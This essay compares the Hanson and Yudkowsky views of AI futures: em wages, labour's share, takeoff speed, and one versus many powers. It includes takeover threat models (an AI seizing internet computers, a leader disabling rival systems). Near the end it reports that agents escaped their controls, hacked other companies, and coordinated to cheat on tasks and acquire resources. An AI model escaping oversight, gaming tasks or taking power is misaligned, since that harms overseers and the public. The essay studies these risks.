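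Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* studies how humanity could lack control over its future. In what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, competition drives the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. In his historical example, early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to win the fights over land.

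He identifies three things that might prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that win competitions but that nobody wants. Without one, competitors might still agree on limits and enforce them. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did this in the 1970s by assigning numbered fishing spots by lot and rotating through them. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that a community could safely ignore its rivals. The sea once protected hunter-gatherers on remote islands in this way.

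Assadi turns this into a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future. Someone might put the chance of no world government at 60 percent, the chance of no strong coordination in that case at 70 percent, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage if both are missing at 50 percent. Multiplying these gives 21 percent. The bound applies only if one thinks competition is sure to prevail when all three are missing, and it assumes that humanity survives. People could also be well off in a future nobody chose, so the chance of subsistence incomes could be lower than 21 percent. Even so, someone would need to be very confident in at least one of the three safeguards to dismiss the danger.

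Ems might coordinate unusually well. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, argued in 2010 that copies of one emulation could form a "superorganism" whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group, and that such groups might make global coordination problems easier to solve. Hanson had already suggested that a family of copies might keep its price up by deciding centrally how many copies to make.

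This only helps against competition from inside the family. If the best clan of lawyers is 20 percent more productive than the next best, it can charge about 20 percent more before clients switch. To charge much more than that, it would need a deal with its rivals. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a review on a personal blog, asks how far above subsistence such restraint would keep wages, since living on 1 percent more than subsistence is very different from living on 50 percent more.

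Dai asked what would stop competition between superorganisms from driving them to subsistence too. A commenter replied that a very large mind could use more resources by growing, without reproducing. That growth might not create more poor people, even if the mind came to have a billion bodies.

### Would these lives be good?

In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson says our descendants will be "basically happy" even while living at subsistence. *The Age of Em* argues this more fully. Ems are poor in that their wages barely cover their costs, but they needn't suffer hunger, pain or sickness, and they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds. Employers also want productive workers, who tend to be happier. Hanson thinks most ems would see the end of a spur as a part of their life they chose not to remember, rather than as a death.

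The link between productivity and happiness is the weak point. Among people today, happiness may help productivity, or success at work may make people happy, but neither is much evidence about a labour market where employers can search through thousands of minds and copy whichever does the work most cheaply. Assadi notes that digital minds might evolve to take more joy in their work or to be more afraid of doing it badly. In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagined investors looking for people with "extreme and pliable values". He mentioned torture as a crude way that someone might try to change an em's values, though he hoped ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary. A worker bred to want to go on living might still want to even when very miserable.

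According to Assadi, Nick Bostrom worries that digital minds might lose conscious experience if it gave them no advantage in economic competition. The economy could then keep growing with nobody in it to benefit. For that to happen, unconscious minds would have to be at least as good at the work, and competition would have to be able to remove consciousness. Ems look fairly safe from such removal, because Hanson assumes that nobody understands emulated brains well enough to change them much. But a machine that never had a human mind may not be conscious in the first place.

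### After trained models

Hanson assumed that ems would arrive while other AI was less than halfway to human ability. In a talk about *The Age of Em*, he said that veteran AI researchers usually told him their field had come 5 to 10 percent of the way in 20 years. At that rate, reaching human ability would take another two to four centuries. Trained models have advanced much faster than that, and nobody has made a human em. His descriptions of em clans, cities and love lives have therefore lost most of their value as a forecast.

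The wage argument holds up better. In 2008 Hanson said his growth forecast needed only machines that could do most important mental tasks as well as people, and a trained model is as easy to copy as an em. But models differ from us more than ems would, so they may overtake people at some tasks long before others. The economist Luis Garicano told the writer Yascha Mounk that radiologists spend only about 30 percent of their time looking at scans, so a machine that reads scans doesn't replace them. *Superintelligence 17* quotes Tyler Cowen as expecting smart machines always to complement people, with the rich employing others as something like personal servants. He and Hanson agree that such jobs could last, but Cowen expects many more of them.

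Workers have long received around 60 percent of all income, according to *What Remains Scarce After AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) explain why owners didn't take more. When there are more hammers than workers to use them, hammers lose value and labor gains it, so accumulating capital raised wages. They argue, in a passage quoted in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, that advanced robotics and AI will break this mechanism, because machines will be able to work without people.

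According to Albrecht's summary in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), they conclude that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global, progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Dos Capital* that they rely on unstated assumptions that are unlikely to hold. Their forecast of extreme inequality does depend on a stable world where rich families can pass their wealth down for generations, but labour's share could fall even if every fortune changed hands.

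This is Malthusian only if AI systems count as part of the population. If a million copies of a model are tools, they are cheap capital, and average human income could be enormous. But if each copy is someone with interests of their own, most of the population may earn only enough to pay for their hardware. AI doesn't make humans breed faster, so the human population would still take centuries to catch up with income, though human wages could collapse within a decade.

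In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests a way for workers to insure against the collapse in wages. He would define an event, for example that by a certain date labour force participation falls from above 35 percent to below 10 percent in under ten years. A fund would split a broad mix of shares, bonds and property into two kinds of claim, one that pays out if the event happens and one that pays out if it doesn't. Workers would buy the first kind. Investors who thought the danger remote would buy the second and earn a better return if they were right.

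Hanson estimates that insuring a job paying $30,000 a year against a 1 percent yearly risk would cost about $300 a year, for a payout of one year's wages. A worker could live on that payout permanently only if it earned about 100 percent a year, which might happen in the explosive economy he expects. At a 5 percent return, the worker would need a payout of $600,000, and the premium would be $6,000 a year. The plan might also pay nothing if jobs disappeared over 15 years instead of ten.

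Mowshowitz objected that insured workers would still suffer if mass unemployment changed society for the worse. Hanson answered that the more people had insurance, the less society would suffer. This is a good answer if the danger is unrest among people with no income. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a different danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation, and that this reason weakens as AI takes over. An insured worker would rely on those same governments to enforce the claim.

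## Many competitors or one winner: Hanson and Yudkowsky

Competition can push wages down only if there are competitors. Yudkowsky thinks there may be none, because the first AI system to become good at improving itself could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it, and its goals would then determine the future. Hanson thinks advances in AI will come from many places and spread, so no project will get far ahead. They argued about this on Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and again at Jane Street, a trading firm, in June 2011.

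### The 2008 debate

The collected debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky opens with UberTool, a company Hanson made up. UberTool has tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, repeat the process until its costs are far below everyone else's, and then take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

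The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. Engelbart was years ahead of almost everyone, yet his team never became radically productive, even at making tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks the team fell short because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

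Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project was "insufficiently recursive". A mouse might make an engineer quicker, but the engineer's brain still does nearly all the inventing, and the mouse doesn't improve the brain. If tools do a tenth of the work of inventing better tools, making them infinitely fast would speed up the whole job by only about 11 percent. An AI system that did all the research would have no such limit. The mathematician I. J. Good had made this argument in 1964, in a passage that jefftk (2026) quotes in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed us at all such activities could design even better machines.

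How explosive this would be depends on how quickly the easy improvements run out. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If every doubling needs the same amount of research, the next ones take 6 months, 3 months and so on, and in theory they all fit into two years. But if each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, every one takes 12 months.

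Hanson also listed conditions that widen or narrow the gaps between competitors. The gaps are wider when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. They are narrower when competitors leak information, share standards or buy inputs from one another. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while the gains from farming and industry were much less one-sided. Hanson attributes the difference mainly to information leaks, which had become much more common by the time of farming and industry.

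Yudkowsky agreed with every item on the list and added several more, including recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement, and whether a winner can shut others out. For example, an AI that seized the internet's poorly defended computers might then defend them against other AIs.

### The 2011 debate

In a debate at Jane Street, Yudkowsky argued that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. Hanson argued against the motion. In a post afterwards, he said the main issue was how big the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. A team that found one very big insight might build an AI that could find the next one before anybody else.

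Hanson doubts there are many like that. His reason, as summarized by the research group AI Impacts, is that studies suggest innovation consists mostly of small advances, with an occasional bigger one. This is good evidence about what usually happens, but Yudkowsky's case is about an exception, and Hanson's own history of growth includes a few exceptions.

### How fast, and how many?

People who contrast "Hansonian" with "Yudkowskian" futures often confuse how fast AI changes the world with how many agents hold power afterwards. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, measures speed by how many years of technical progress, at the old human pace, will happen in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months and then produces centuries of progress in months, weeks or even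 days. On what she calls the slow view, AI also has to automate physical work before progress explodes, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. She suspects that most people who aren't worried expect no takeoff at all.

If "fast" covers anything that happens within a few years, there are four possible combinations:

| | One power | Many powers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | One AI system improves itself and takes control, as Yudkowsky fears | Many ems or AI systems compete in an economy that doubles every few weeks or months, as Hanson expects |
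| Gradual | A world government forms, or one state or company slowly absorbs its rivals | Countries and companies adopt AI over decades, much as they adopted electricity |

Hanson's view counts as a fast takeoff, despite the label "Hansonian slow takeoff". In a 2023 post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected a transition "sometime in the next few centuries" that would last roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster.

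Power could also become concentrated without a sudden jump in AI's abilities. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026) warns that AI's productivity gains may come with a concentration of global power that undermines political institutions. He thinks societies can reduce this danger by strengthening the local foundations of those institutions.

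### What a six-month lead is worth

Speed still affects how many powers are likely to survive, because a lead of a given length is a larger advantage when growth is faster. Suppose the leader's ability doubles every *d* months and a rival follows the same path *L* months behind. The leader's ability has doubled *L*/*d* times since it was at the rival's current level, so the leader is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as able as the rival.

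A six-month lead gives the leader about 1.4 times its rival's ability if ability doubles every year, 4 times if it doubles every three months, and 64 times if it doubles every month. Cotra similarly says that a country six months ahead in AI could probably impose its will on everyone else if those six months were worth centuries of weapons research.

The formula assumes that both sides grow equally fast. If the leader doubles every month and the rival every two months, the ratio between them grows by a factor of 64 each year. Yudkowsky's argument implies something like this, since the better AI would also do better research. But the rival could grow faster, perhaps because copying is easier than discovering or because it has more chips.

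The formula also assumes that ideas don't leak. If rivals learn everything the leader knows within a month, a six-month head start shrinks to one month. If ability doubles monthly, the leader is then ahead by a factor of 2 instead of 64. But leaks would have to be very quick to do this. An engineer who changes jobs every two years spreads secrets fast enough to limit the lead when ability doubles once a year, but not when it doubles every month.

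Even a factor of 64 is decisive only if the leader can use it to stop its rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, model this as a race between attack and defence. In their simplest version, one power wins if the time the first system needs to attack is shorter than the second system's lag plus the time it needs to prepare a defence. With a lag of 60 days, an attack that takes 6 and a defence that takes 3, a single winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15 days and an attack that takes 30, the chance drops to about 0.3 percent. (Both results allow for a few days' uncertainty.)

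The time an AI takes to develop cancels out of their model because they assume it is the same for both systems. Speed still matters, since a much more capable system could probably plan an attack in less time, while the lag between two laboratories might stay at six months. The result is also only as believable as two further assumptions, that the first system wants to disable all the others and that a successful attack is permanent.

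### Can values survive change?

If one system does win, its goals matter more than anything else. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that those goals would almost certainly be terrible for us. Hanson read the book the day it came out and reviewed it on Overcoming Bias.

Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) summarizes Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in two parts. First, even if we know how evolution or training shaped a mind, we can predict little about what it will want in new circumstances. For example, nobody could have predicted from our evolution that we would like sucralose, a sweetener. So we can't predict what today's AI systems will want when they are powerful enough to kill us, and most of the things they could want would lead them to kill us. Second, very few possible minds are happy or embody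 anything of value, so training is unlikely to produce one.

Hanson objects that this argument also applies to our own descendants. They too will change through selection and something like training, and they will eventually outnumber and overpower anyone who stays as we are. We can't predict what they will want either. If the argument is sound, he says, we should try to prevent them from existing as well.

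Some people told Hanson that AI is different because it may change faster. He answered that human culture also changes values quickly, and that he wasn't sure why clock time should matter rather than how much the creatures involved experience. Others told him that human desires are harder to reshape, but he sees much less difference there. He also doubts that joy is rare, that we can learn nothing from training, and that people can influence AI only at the start. He thinks there might instead be a long period in which people see how AI systems behave and reward them accordingly.

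A commenter replied that valuable things can last because "fun-loving sentients" choose to make others like themselves. Most ways of putting iron together don't make a good engine, and random changes to a car's blueprint will break it, but engineers can make intelligent changes that keep the engine running.

I find no way to apply this analogy to AI without first settling how well people can steer it.

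Developers do change their models on purpose, and the book claims they do it too badly to keep anything we value. The reply answers Hanson's charge that the book condemns all changed descendants, since parents and teachers can work to pass their values on. Yet nobody designed most of the cultural change of the last few thousand years, and few people think it destroyed everything worthwhile. A defender of the book could say that this change was safe because everyone involved had a human brain. Hanson seems to have anticipated this argument, since he added on 17 September that Yudkowsky and Soares probably regard culture as minor compared with DNA.

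The reply also makes Hanson's competitive future look worse. If values last only when someone works to preserve them, that work takes resources, and competitors who skip it will tend to win. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to want some central control over competition.

But Yudkowsky's side doesn't think central control would be enough. In September 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2025) considered a single AI project under tight international controls, with all other development banned, and wrote that by far the most likely result "is that we all die".

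### Would several superhuman AIs be safer?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that, on balance, humanity would be safer with many superintelligences than with one. If each new superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single winner gives humanity a 10 percent chance of a good result. In a large population of them, about 10 percent would share our values, and humans might survive as a junior partner in a coalition, as small countries sometimes do.

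Having many systems helps only if they turn out differently from one another. If every laboratory uses much the same training method and that method has a flaw, there could be a 90 percent chance that all the systems are hostile. Even if a tenth were friendly, the other nine-tenths might agree to divide the world among themselves.

Competition could also kill people without any AI meaning to. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humans could become civilian casualties in a long war between AIs. We need clean air, farmland and a narrow range of temperatures, and the AIs might need none of these. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that many groups might become able to launch civilization-threatening attacks, and that each AI might keep trying to take over.

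The same post argues that aiming for a single authority is also dangerous. That authority could lock in bad values permanently, and ruthless people would fight to run it. Rival countries might attack first if they expected the attempt to succeed. Several AIs are probably safer if they are easy to defend against and have different goals, but neither condition is guaranteed.

### The evidence in late 2026

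The race is close so far, as Hanson would expect. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of general ability and was three points behind on another. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only some months behind. These comparisons cover only released models, so they can't rule out a larger lead inside a laboratory.

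Both men misjudged how AI would develop. In 2021 Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning, the method behind today's models, had scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. He concluded that reality can be more extreme than the cautious part of his case. In 2008 Hanson had praised Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense knowledge, but general learning methods have done far better, which favours Yudkowsky. The huge amounts of data and computing those methods needed support Hanson's side, as does the fact that several companies reached similar results at about the same time.

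Recent signs favour Yudkowsky on speed, because AI is starting to speed up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #193* (2026), Anthropic has told investors that it may soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. jefftk reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027. According to Cole's *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026), the economist Anton Korinek, who leads research at Anthropic, warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years.

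Forecasts like these can place events too early. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their own *AI 2027* scenario. They raised that estimate to about 75 percent in July. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress than occurred.

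Hanson's older predictions about timing have done badly. AI Impacts records his view that the AI boom of the time looked no different from earlier ones, and that there was good reason to doubt human-level AI was only five years away. A transition beginning in 2027 would fall within "the next few centuries", but right at the start.

There are still serious doubters. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that economists and AI insiders still disagree widely about AI's effects, even when they have incentives to agree. *What will be left for us to work on?* argues that we should take recursive self-improvement seriously but not be alarmed by it. Past technologies such as electricity had to go through several stages between invention and economic impact, and better AI may not shorten all of them.

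The evidence on speed doesn't show that one project will win. If every leading laboratory speeds up together, the result could be Hanson's economy of many competitors, much sooner than he expected. But Yudkowsky's side has always expected the break to come when AI can do AI research by itself, so a close race before that point is little evidence of what will happen after it.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe a different warning sign. They write that in May 2026 AI agents at OpenAI began escaping their controls and reached the internet, and that by July some were hacking other companies. They also report that large groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These incidents show that the number of agents is a poor measure of the number of competitors, since a million copies that act together may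 amount to one. The incidents don't show that any one system can outpace the rest of the world.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that it is best to wait to act on most problems until they appear in a substantial form, though there could be exceptions. Agents that break out and attack other companies seem substantial enough to meet his test. Outsiders would need to compare the laboratories' best unreleased models every few months to find out whether one project is pulling away. If the gap between the models widened as AI took over more of the research, Yudkowsky's forecast of one winner would become much more likely.
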